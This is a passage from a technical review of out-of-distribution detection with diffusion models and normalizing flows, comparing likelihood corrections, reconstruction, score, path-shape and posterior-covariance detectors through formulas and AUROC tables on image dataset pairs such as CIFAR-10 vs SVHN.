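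They also measured the two terms on real images, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as the outliers. This required an SVHN denoiser, which a real detector would not have. SVHN digits were much easier to denoise than the photographs, and the mismatch offset only 18 to 51% of that advantage, depending on the pair and the noise level, so the digits still had the lower error. The sum of the estimated terms matched the observed gap to within 8.3%. The explanation therefore accounts for nearly all of the reversal on these two pairs, which are the most strongly reversed in their benchmark.

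Likelihood has the same structure. If a model has learned $p$ perfectly, its average NLL on outliers minus its average NLL on ID data is

$$H(q)-H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits that an ideal compressor needs, and the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. A set of simple outliers with low entropy can have the lower NLL for the same reason that it can have the lower reconstruction error. The resemblance is no accident, because the variational bound of a diffusion model is largely a weighted sum of denoising errors. Abandoning likelihood for reconstruction changes the weights and leaves the difference in difficulty in place.

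Strictly, the decomposition applies only to the squared error of an ideal one-pass denoiser. DDPM-OOD runs the whole denoising chain, adds a perceptual distance and combines many noise levels, all of which could reduce the advantage of easy outliers. Baselines run by Graham and colleagues suggest that reconstruction methods need some way to reduce it. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, an ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.032, as badly reversed as any raw likelihood, and diffusion reconstruction from a single noise level reached 0.378. DDPM-OOD scored 0.979 in their tests, but only 0.390 when Heng and colleagues ran their own version.

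### Score size

A detector can also use the score, the gradient of the log density, without reconstructing anything. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, began with the length of the score vector. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, a point where the density is low should have a long score. But the score is also close to zero where the density is flat and at the top of a small isolated peak, however low the density is there. With a network trained on FashionMNIST, scores at the lowest noise level were long for CIFAR-10 photographs, but MNIST digits had scores about as long as those of FashionMNIST images.

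More noise helps with isolated bumps because it blurs the density. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution on a line that has most of its mass around 10, a sparse region around 30 and a small bump at 50. Blurring with a standard deviation of 0.1 or even 10 only flattens the bump, and the score near its top stays close to zero. At 20, the main mass spreads far enough to reach the bump, and the score there begins to point back towards the inliers. But with this much blurring, outliers close to the main mass have scores of the same length as the inliers, although a lower noise level would have separated them.

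Their method, MSMA, therefore uses a whole range of noise levels, ten in the FashionMNIST example. If $s(x,\sigma)$ is the network's estimate of the score at noise level $\sigma$, each image gives a vector of lengths, and the outlier score is

$$S_{\text{MSMA}}(x)=-\log g\big(v(x)\big),\qquad v(x)=\big(\sigma_1\|s(x,\sigma_1)\|,\ \dots,\ \sigma_L\|s(x,\sigma_L)\|\big),$$

where $g$ is a density fitted to the vectors of the ID training images. For $g$, Mahmood and colleagues tried a Gaussian mixture and a small flow. As an alternative, they used the distance from $v(x)$ to the nearest ID vectors. The score network itself also has to be trained on the ID data.

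MSMA is more closely related to reconstruction than it appears. Its version of diffusion adds noise without shrinking the image, so Tweedie's formula gives $s(x,\sigma)=(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. Each entry of $v(x)$ is the distance the denoiser moves the image, divided by $\sigma$. The important difference from reconstruction is the density model, which plays the same role as in DoSE. It flags unusually short scores as well as unusually long ones, so easy outliers no longer pass simply because the denoiser has little to correct. They still pass if all ten lengths fall within the normal range for ID images.

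### Path shape

A diffusion model's deterministic differential equation, which also gives its exact likelihood, connects every image to a point in pure noise. DiffPath, the method of Heng and colleagues, follows this path from the image to the noise and measures its shape. After a rescaling of the image, the path obeys

$$d\bar x_t=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,d\gamma_t,$$

where $\gamma_t$ increases with the noise level and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, which is the score multiplied by a negative factor. This makes $\epsilon_\theta$ the velocity along the path. Its length is the rate of change, and the way it varies from one step to the next indicates the curvature.

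The simpler version, DiffPath-1D, condenses the curvature into a single number:

$$T_{\text{1D}}(x)=\sqrt{\sum_t\|\partial_t\epsilon_\theta\|^2},\qquad \partial_t\epsilon_\theta\approx\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+\Delta t},t+\Delta t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\Delta t}.$$

Computing the differences takes little extra computation, since following the path already requires the velocities. Heng and colleagues describe them as derivatives with respect to time alone, but the image also changes between the two evaluations, so the formula approximates the total change in velocity. A kernel density estimate fitted to the values of ID images then gives the outlier score, so unusually high and unusually low values both count as outliers.

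Unlike the methods above, DiffPath does not need a network trained on the ID data. Heng and colleagues found that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, or on CelebA faces also maps images from other datasets to nearly Gaussian noise. They therefore use one network for every task and need the ID images only to fit the density estimate. A high outlier score then means that an image's path has an unusual shape for the ID dataset, whether or not the network was trained on similar images. Training still matters, because a network with random weights averaged an AUROC of 0.501. Training on ID data also helps, since the CelebA network did better than the ImageNet one when CelebA was the ID dataset.

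The finding that path statistics under a single borrowed network differ between datasets is empirical, and the theory behind it is suggestive at best. Heng and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions equals a weighted sum, over all noise levels, of the squared distance between their scores. But the theorem requires a separate score function for each distribution, and the detector has only one network. The theorem also concerns the distance between two score vectors, which can be large even when the vectors have the same length.

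Equal lengths cause DiffPath-1D to fail in practice. For a Gaussian with mean $a$ and unit variance, Heng and colleagues calculate that the rate of change and the curvature both equal $\|a\|e^{-t}$, so a second Gaussian centred at $-a$ has exactly the same values. Colour negatives are the corresponding case for photographs. When pixel values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, turning an image into its negative reverses every sign, which mirrors the path. DiffPath-1D therefore cannot distinguish CIFAR-10 from its own negatives (AUROC 0.500).

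DiffPath-6D fixes this by keeping the signs. For a vector $u$, let $\langle u\rangle_k=\sum_i u_i^k$ be the sum of the $k$-th powers of its entries. The six statistics are

$$\sum_t\langle\epsilon_\theta\rangle_k\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_t\langle\partial_t\epsilon_\theta\rangle_k\qquad\text{for }k=1,2,3,$$

and a Gaussian mixture fitted to the ID images shows which combinations are common. The first and third powers change sign when the image does, and the AUROC on the negatives rises to 0.994.

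### Local geometry

The remaining detectors use the derivative of the score or of the denoiser, which describes how the output changes in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. SCOPED, which Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, designed to need very few network runs, divides the squared length of the score by the curvature of the log density:

$$T(x)=\frac{\|\nabla\log p_t(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p_t(x)}.$$

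The numerator and the denominator have the same average over samples from $p_t$, by a classical identity. A zero-mean Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions shows why this could help with detection. The numerator is $\|x\|^2/\sigma^4$ and the denominator is $d/\sigma^2$, so $T(x)=\|x\|^2/(d\sigma^2)$. Nearly all samples lie in a shell far from the centre, where $\|x\|^2$ is close to $d\sigma^2$ and the ratio is close to 1. The ratio's standard deviation over samples is only about 0.026 in 3,072 dimensions. At the centre, where the density is highest, the ratio is 0. SCOPED thus serves the same purpose as the typicality test, without calculating a likelihood.

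The denominator is the trace of a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix, which would take too long to compute entry by entry. Barkley and colleagues estimate it with Hutchinson's method. One draws a random vector $z$, for instance with entries of +1 and −1, and calculates $z^\top Az$, whose average over all such vectors equals the trace of $A$. Computing $Az$ takes about as long as one run of the network, and a single $z$ is often enough.

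We should expect a ratio near 1 only if the model has learned the ID distribution itself. Barkley and colleagues found this pattern with a simulated humanoid robot. When a model was trained on recordings of one task, either standing or walking, recordings of that task had ratios close to 1, and those of the other task had higher and more scattered ratios. For images, however, they use Heng and colleagues' CelebA network for every ID dataset, so a CIFAR-10 photograph may not have a ratio near 1. They therefore fit a kernel density estimate $h$ to the ratios of ID images and use $-\log h(T(x))$ as the outlier score, taking the larger of the values at a low and a medium noise level. As with DiffPath-1D, this method misses outliers whose ratios at these levels are typical of ID images.

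EigenScore looks at the uncertainty left after denoising. The denoiser returns only the average of the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one, while their covariance describes how much they differ and in which directions. Miyasawa's identity, a companion to Tweedie's formula, gives this posterior covariance from the derivative of the denoiser:

$$\operatorname{Cov}[x\mid x_t]=\frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

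If small changes to the noisy image hardly affect the output, the clean image is well determined. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, add up the $K$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the covariance, which are the variances along the directions of greatest uncertainty:

$$S_{\text{Eigen}}(x)=\sum_t\frac{m_t(x)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad m_t(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\big(\operatorname{Cov}[x\mid x_t]\big).$$

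Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $m_t$ on ID training images. The detector repeats the measurement with several draws of noise. To find the eigenvalues, it shifts the noisy image slightly back and forth along $K$ directions, measures how the output changes, and adjusts the directions towards those that change the output most, repeating until the directions stop changing. The denoiser must be trained on ID data, and only high values count as out-of-distribution.

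Shoushtari and colleagues argue that outliers must have higher values. Their proof shows that the ID denoiser makes smaller errors on ID images than another denoiser does. A detector instead applies one denoiser to two kinds of images. The researchers conclude that the ID denoiser will have a larger average error on outliers than on ID images, but this ignores that one kind may be harder to denoise than the other, and the SVHN measurements contradict it. Their illustration also compares two denoisers on the same images, passing CelebA faces through a model trained on faces and a model trained on CIFAR-100.

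The argument for keeping only the largest eigenvalues relies on a lemma that is also wrong. According to the lemma, all the eigenvalues approach the noise variance under very heavy noise, so the small ones carry no information. But pixel values are bounded, so the variance of the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one is bounded too, however heavy the noise. Javid and colleagues, including Shoushtari, prove for mixtures of Gaussians that the covariance of these clean images approaches that of the ID data as a whole. In that limit the covariance is the same for every input, which is a better reason to avoid heavy noise.

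None of this shows that posterior covariance is a bad signal, and a model that Javid and colleagues solve exactly shows how it can succeed where reconstruction fails. Imagine ID data on two parallel sheets, with the outliers on a third sheet halfway between them. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the sheets matters, so let it be +1 or −1 for ID points and 0 for outliers. When the noise is heavy, a noisy point could have come from either ID sheet. The best ID denoiser hedges by returning a value near the average, 0, which is almost perfect for the outliers and wrong for every ID point. When the noise is light, the denoiser moves each point to the nearer ID sheet, and the outliers have the larger error. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the coordinate, their formulas give these averages:

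| Noise $\sigma$ | Squared error, ID | Squared error, outliers | Posterior variance, ID | Posterior variance, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The error is higher for the outliers at the lowest noise level but lower for them at the other two. The posterior variance is higher for the outliers in every row, because one cannot tell which sheet a point in the middle came from. This difference almost disappears under heavy noise, when every point is ambiguous.

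This signal is particularly good at detecting outliers midway between clusters of ID data. In the single-pixel example, the posterior variance is 0.5 whatever the input, so it cannot separate the low-contrast outliers from ID values. The signal can also fail in real networks. When Javid and colleagues measured how strongly the output of their trained denoisers reacted to small changes, SVHN images produced about the same reaction as ID images, or a weaker one. Some intermediate layers reacted more strongly to SVHN, but later layers can weaken or cancel such a response before it reaches the output.

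DUO therefore measures sensitivity inside the network. It adds noise to the test image, shifts the noisy image by a small amount $\delta$ back and forth in 32 random directions $v_j$, and records how the activations $\phi$ of one intermediate layer respond:

$$r_j=\frac{\phi(x_t+\delta v_j)-\phi(x_t-\delta v_j)}{2\delta},\qquad C=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32}r_jr_j^\top.$$

The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $C$, averaged over a few noise levels. This is different from measuring whether the activations themselves are unusual. Suppose a feature equals $x$ for ID inputs between 0 and 1, and $2(x-2)$ for outliers between 2 and 2.5. If the inputs are spread evenly within each range, the feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, so they can't distinguish the groups, but the feature changes twice as fast with $x$ for the outliers.

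The second ingredient is the ordinary reconstruction error, from a single pass of the denoiser at each of several noise levels. DUO adds the standardised measurements, $z_R$ for reconstruction and $z_J$ for sensitivity, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{DUO}}(x)=\gamma z_R(x)+(1-\gamma)z_J(x).$$

Giving reconstruction error a moderate weight raised the AUROC even in one case where it ranked outliers the wrong way round on its own. On ID images, reconstruction error and sensitivity tended to move in opposite directions, so adding them cancelled some of the ordinary variation between images and made the remaining shift in sensitivity easier to detect. Too much weight on reconstruction error reversed the ranking again. Javid and colleagues set $\gamma$ and choose the layer using only ID images, and the denoiser must also be trained on the ID data.

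## What happens when the same corrections are applied to diffusion models and continuous flows?

DoSE used a Glow and DUO uses a diffusion model, so a gap between their published AUROCs could come from the score or from the model. Computing several scores from one trained model separates these two effects. Researchers can do this with diffusion models and continuous flows because both have likelihoods, so the older corrections apply to them directly.

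### Raw likelihood fails here too

Three groups measured the likelihoods of the newer models in different ways. Heng and colleagues used the variational bound of a diffusion model. Kamkari and colleagues trained their own diffusion models and followed the deterministic differential equation in 25 steps. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used flow matching, which trains a continuous flow directly. Flow matching mixes an image $x$ with Gaussian noise $z$ as $x_t=(1-t)z+tx$, and the network learns to predict $x-z$, the direction from the noise to the image. An equation solver that follows these directions turns noise into an image, and running it backwards turns an image into noise. The AUROCs for raw likelihood were:

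| Test pair | Heng and colleagues | Kamkari and colleagues | Bomatter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.574 | 0.360 | 0.496 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The familiar reversal on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is as strong as it was with Glow, and raw likelihood again needs no correction when SVHN is the ID dataset. The groups disagree only on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, possibly because they prepared the faces differently. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version of CelebA.

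Kamkari and colleagues also found that their models usually assigned lower likelihoods to images the models had generated than to outliers. A model trained on CIFAR-10 thus assigns high density to images of house numbers but almost never generates one.

### Does the recovered noise look Gaussian?

A perfect flow turns ID images into standard Gaussian vectors, whose 3,072 entries are independent. Bomatter and colleagues therefore treat each vector $z$ as 3,072 separate draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian, so a single image provides enough data for a statistical test.

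The likelihood reflects little of this information because its latent term depends only on the length of $z$. A vector of 3,072 ones has the typical length, $\sqrt{3072}$, so its latent term is also typical, even though the vector is clearly not random noise.

Their detector, SITN, computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the $D$ entries from the smallest, $z_{(1)}$, to the largest, $z_{(D)}$, and compares their spread with the cumulative distribution $\Phi$ of a standard Gaussian:

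$$S_{\text{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)})+\ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

It rises if the entries have the wrong mean, variance or shape of distribution. Since it sorts the entries, it ignores where in the image they came from. The second statistic looks for spatial patterns. It takes the power spectrum of $z$, which measures how strongly each frequency is present, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean:

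$$S_{\text{CV}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{PSD}}}{\mu_{\text{PSD}}}.$$

For independent Gaussian noise, this ratio is close to 1. A regular pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio. For example, if one of 3,072 frequencies held a tenth of the total power, the ratio would be about 5.6.

A calibration set converts each statistic into a quantile, the fraction $\hat F$ of ID images with a lower value, and the larger quantile becomes the outlier score:

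$$S_{\text{SITN}}=\max\big(\hat F_{\text{AD}}(S_{\text{AD}}),\ \hat F_{\text{CV}}(S_{\text{CV}})\big).$$

A threshold of 0.95 on this maximum would falsely flag more than 5% of ID images (9.75% if the two statistics are independent), because each image has two chances to exceed it. Bomatter and colleagues therefore set the threshold using a second group of held-out ID images. They also prove a loose upper bound on the false-alarm rate. For a 5% target and 5,000 calibration images, it guarantees only a rate below about 20%, with 95% confidence. The measured rate on CIFAR-10 test images was close to the target.

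There is no such guarantee for missed outliers. The argument that outliers map to non-Gaussian noise concerns whole distributions, and a single outlier can still map to a vector that passes both tests. DiffPath relies on what looks like the opposite observation, that a borrowed diffusion network maps outliers to nearly Gaussian noise. Bomatter and colleagues attribute the difference to their flow being deterministic while a diffusion model is stochastic, but DiffPath also follows a deterministic path. More likely, the two groups mean different things by "Gaussian". Heng and colleagues judged the noise by eye and noticed traces of the original image in some cases, whereas a test on thousands of entries can detect much smaller deviations.

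The next table gives the AUROCs that Bomatter and colleagues measured, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They trained one flow-matching model for each ID dataset and used it to compute every score, adding four more models per dataset for WAIC.

| Test pair | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Complexity | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.105 [.100, .110] | 0.790 [.785, .796] | 0.802 [.796, .808] | 0.782 [.777, .787] | 0.332 [.326, .338] | 0.946 [.943, .949] |
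| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.496 [.488, .503] | 0.421 [.414, .428] | 0.432 [.425, .439] | 0.615 [.608, .623] | 0.450 [.444, .458] | 0.671 [.665, .678] |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.980 [.978, .981] | 0.954 [.951, .957] | 0.984 [.982, .985] | 0.729 [.723, .734] | 0.745 [.739, .750] | 0.986 [.984, .987] |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.999 [.999, .999] | 0.995 [.994, .995] | 0.997 [.997, .998] | 0.884 [.881, .887] | 0.736 [.732, .741] | 0.996 [.995, .996] |
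| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.728 [.721, .734] | 0.688 [.681, .694] | 0.717 [.710, .723] | 0.224 [.218, .230] | 0.609 [.603, .616] | 0.910 [.907, .914] |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.179 [.175, .183] | 0.656 [.651, .661] | 0.776 [.771, .780] | 0.077 [.075, .080] | 0.449 [.444, .454] | 0.986 [.985, .987] |

The intervals come from resampling the test images. They show that most of the differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but they don't include the variation from retraining the flows.

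Typicality and DoSE undo the reversal on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA they do worse than chance, because the faces' likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 images and cluster more tightly around typical values. The images that typicality ranks as most anomalous in the SVHN test are mostly simple CIFAR-10 photographs with constant backgrounds. WAIC fails because likelihoods vary across the five models about as much on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that likelihoods vary less between training runs with flow matching than with Glow.

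SITN has the highest AUROC on five of the six pairs, and the sixth is a near tie. It is known to struggle with plain backgrounds, which leave visible patches in the recovered noise even for ID images, so the Anderson–Darling statistic flags some ordinary photographs. Bomatter and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. SITN averaged 0.85, against 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood, and did worst on contrast changes (0.60) and fog (0.64). There is no evidence yet that SITN can recognise new classes, because all of these tests change an image's appearance and none is a near shift such as CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

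### Two papers disagree about the complexity correction

Heng and colleagues applied the complexity correction to diffusion likelihoods. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but lowered it from 0.990 to 0.080 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over their twelve dataset pairs fell from 0.689 to 0.451. The invented example of a model trained on SVHN illustrated this kind of overcorrection.

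Bomatter and colleagues found a much milder drop on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, to 0.729. On CelebA vs SVHN, the two groups' results are almost opposites, 0.972 and 0.077. The sums below offer a clue:

| A and B | Heng and colleagues: A vs B | B vs A | Sum | Bomatter and colleagues: A vs B | B vs A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.921 | 0.080 | 1.001 | 0.782 | 0.729 | 1.511 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.516 | 0.485 | 1.001 | 0.615 | 0.224 | 0.839 |
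| CelebA and SVHN | 0.972 | 0.028 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 0.884 | 0.961 |

If a detector gives an image the same score regardless of which dataset is ID, swapping the ID and outlier datasets changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1-a$, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. A score based on a trained model should not behave this way, because the model changes with the ID dataset. The sums for Heng and colleagues' raw likelihoods are 1.08, 1.39 and 1.10, but the sums for their corrected scores equal 1 to within rounding.

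File size alone would produce this pattern. Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.077 for file size on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Reversing the sign of the score turns this into 0.923, which is within 0.002 of the 0.921 in the table. Perhaps the file size outweighed the NLL because the two terms were in different units. Using one model for all the ID datasets would also make the sums equal 1. Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers.

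The AUROC of 0.077 is also puzzling. Subtracting the file size can push a digit's score below a face's only if the digit has the larger file. For the AUROC to fall from 0.179 to 0.077, the digit must have had the larger file in at least a tenth of face-digit pairs. If the 0.972 reflects file size alone, the digit had the larger file in only about 3% of pairs in the other experiment.

The obvious differences in method do not settle the matter:

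- **Compressor.** Bomatter and colleagues used PNG. Heng and colleagues took their code from the public repository for likelihood regret and do not name the compressor.
- **Resizing.** Both groups reduced the faces to 32 by 32 pixels, although details such as the cropping may differ.
- **Score direction.** The formula of Bomatter and colleagues has the same sign as the original, while Heng and colleagues do not state theirs. Reversing it would turn their 0.972 into 0.028, close to 0.077, but would also turn their 0.921 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN into 0.079, far from 0.782.

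The cause is therefore unknown. Kamkari and colleagues made a third measurement, using a flow with more flexible coupling layers than Glow. The correction raised CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.063 to 0.835. It lowered SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.771 and SVHN vs CelebA from 0.996 to 0.639. All three papers show overcorrection on simple ID data, but only one shows the near-total reversal to 0.080, which is probably not typical.

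### Likelihood ratios

Kamkari and colleagues also tried Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio on this flow. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was only 0.299, compared with 0.931 in the original experiments with PixelCNN++, and on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 it fell to 0.302.

A diffusion model can provide a likelihood ratio without a second network, as Joseph Goodier and Neill Campbell proposed in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The variational bound is a sum of terms for different noise levels. At low levels, the network mainly models fine detail, which outliers often share with the ID data, while only the broader structure of an image survives at higher levels. Goodier and Campbell evaluate one model's bound at several levels to build their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, so the same model also provides the background term. They reported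 results comparable to those of the best generative detectors at the time.

When Kamkari and colleagues ran this ratio on their own diffusion models, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN rose from 0.064 with raw likelihood to 0.829. But it fell from 0.996 to 0.326 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, and from 0.996 to 0.224 on MNIST vs FashionMNIST. These numbers may understate the original method's performance, because the team had to adapt it from the variational bound to a different formulation of diffusion. The results still show that a ratio can worsen detection on pairs where likelihood already works.

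### Gradients with respect to the weights

Training a finished model a little further on a single new image should hardly change its weights if the image is familiar, and should change them more if it is foreign. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) bases an outlier score on this idea. The outlier score uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, whereas the score in diffusion models is a gradient with respect to the image.

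In theory, this gradient has an advantage over likelihood because it does not depend on how the image is encoded. Re-encoding adds a term to the log-likelihood that does not involve the weights, so the term drops out of the gradient. Switching twenty CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed their likelihoods by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, compared with a gap of about 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow.

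Weights differ greatly in the usual size of their gradients. The Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p\,(\nabla_\theta\log p)^\top$ over images that the model generates, provides the natural correction:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\log p(x)\|_F^2=\nabla_\theta\log p(x)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(x).$$

But for a Glow with 44 million weights, $F$ would fill about 7,700 terabytes. Dauncey and colleagues found that its diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others, so they replaced each layer's part of $F$ with a multiple of the identity matrix. What remains is the squared length of the gradient in each layer $j$. Its logarithm is roughly Gaussian over ID images, with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and the outlier score adds up how unusual the layers' values are:

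$$S_{\text{Fisher}}(x)=-\sum_j\log\mathcal N\big(\log f_j(x);\mu_j,\sigma_j^2\big),\qquad f_j(x)=\|\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(x)\|^2.$$

They compared this score with single-image typicality on five datasets, using the same models for both. With Glow, the Fisher score had an average AUROC of 0.852 over the twenty ordered pairs of datasets, against 0.726 for typicality. With diffusion models, the Fisher score averaged 0.726 and typicality 0.704, and each did better on ten pairs. The Fisher score had the higher AUROC on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 (0.964 against 0.697), but the lower one on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (0.557 against 0.901).

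Dauncey and colleagues suggest that its smaller lead on diffusion models may come from the number of layers, since their Glow had 1,353 and their diffusion model had 276. Another possible reason is that they used only the variational bound's term for the last denoising step, with one draw of noise, because calculating the full bound and its gradient took about a minute per image. This term alone reproduced the usual reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the comparison does not show how either score would do with the full bound.

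### Likelihood and local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues explain that a region can have high density but little probability mass if it is thin in many directions. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts nearly all its mass on a flat Gaussian sheet with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.0001, and one thousandth of its mass on a separate Gaussian thread with standard deviations of 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The density at the centre of the thread is then about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

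The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of directions in which one can move without leaving the region. It is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. Simple outliers should resemble the thread, with a high likelihood and a low LID. The detector therefore flags an image if either its likelihood or its LID is low, with a separate threshold for each.

Both kinds of backbone allow an estimate of the LID. In a flow, one takes the derivative of the map from latent vectors to images and counts how many directions it stretches by more than a small cut-off $\tau$. In a diffusion model, the score at a very low noise level points straight back towards the region where the data lie. The score vectors of many slightly noisy copies of an image therefore span the directions that lead out of the region. If $A$ is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, and $s_i(A)$ are its singular values, the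 estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)\approx 3072-\#\{i: s_i(A)>\tau\}.$$

The flow's AUROC depends a good deal on the cut-off $\tau$. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, it was 0.730 and 0.737 with two fixed values of $\tau$. Matching $\tau$ to a simpler dimension estimate from the training images, which requires only ID data, raised it to 0.936.

The results on the two backbones are very similar:

| Test pair | Flow, likelihood | Flow, likelihood and LID | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, likelihood and LID |
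|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

However, the AUROC for two thresholds differs slightly from the usual AUROC. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues take the pair of thresholds that catches the most outliers, and they measure the area under the resulting curve. A real user could not choose the best pair without seeing the outliers. The measure also cannot fall below the AUROC of likelihood alone, because the LID threshold can always be set so low that it never flags anything. The unchanged values on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 are therefore not evidence that the method avoids overcorrection.

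### Which corrections carry over?

Comparing these results with those on earlier backbones shows how much each score depends on the model. The last column shows whether the correction worsens detection on a pair where likelihood already works well.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Glow or similar flow | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, diffusion or flow matching | SVHN vs CIFAR-10, diffusion or flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
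| Typicality, single image | 0.845, 0.860 | 0.790, 0.901 | 0.954, 0.992 |
| DoSE, kernel estimates | 0.973 | 0.802 | 0.984 |
| Complexity, PNG | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.729 |
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.332 | 0.745 |
| Fisher score | 0.875 | 0.557 | 0.954 |
| Likelihood and LID | 0.936 | 0.944 | 0.996 |

Among the older corrections, typicality carries over best, and it loses little performance on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. It still misses outliers with ordinary likelihoods. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, Dauncey and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.368 with Glow and 0.341 with diffusion. The complexity correction with PNG gives almost the same AUROC on Glow and on flow matching, and it overcorrects on simple in-distribution data with every backbone tested so far. Combining likelihood with LID also transfers, with the reservation about its two thresholds.

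DoSE loses much of its advantage with flow matching. Its latent and volume terms come from the map that a flow has learned, and a flow-matching network learns a different map than Glow's coupling layers do. WAIC's original result does not carry over at all, which fits the earlier failure to reproduce it even with Glow.

The corrections also leave the hardest pairs largely unsolved. In these comparisons, no likelihood correction on a fixed diffusion or flow-matching backbone exceeded 0.671 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, although reconstruction and other kinds of score did. On the near shift CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Heng and colleagues measured 0.521 with the raw diffusion likelihood and 0.519 after the complexity correction.

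## Which detectors score higher on far and near shifts?

On far shifts, a corrected Glow matches the best diffusion detectors in one published comparison and scores well below them in another. On near shifts, most detectors of both kinds do little better than chance. EigenScore and DUO are exceptions, but mainly when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset. The averages that papers report hide much of this because they mix far and near pairs, and sometimes cover different pairs for different detectors.

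### DoSE, MSMA and DiffPath on far shifts

Heng and colleagues list an average AUROC of 0.931 for DiffPath and 0.928 for DoSE. But the DiffPath average covers twelve dataset pairs and the DoSE average only nine, because DoSE has no results with Textures as the outliers. DiffPath averages 0.968 on the three Textures pairs, which raises its overall figure. On the nine pairs that the detectors share, it drops slightly behind DoSE:

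| Test pair | DoSE | MSMA | DiffPath | LMD | Typicality | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.992 | 0.870 | 0.390 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.557 | 0.848 | 0.659 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.571 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.604 | 0.548 | 0.536 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
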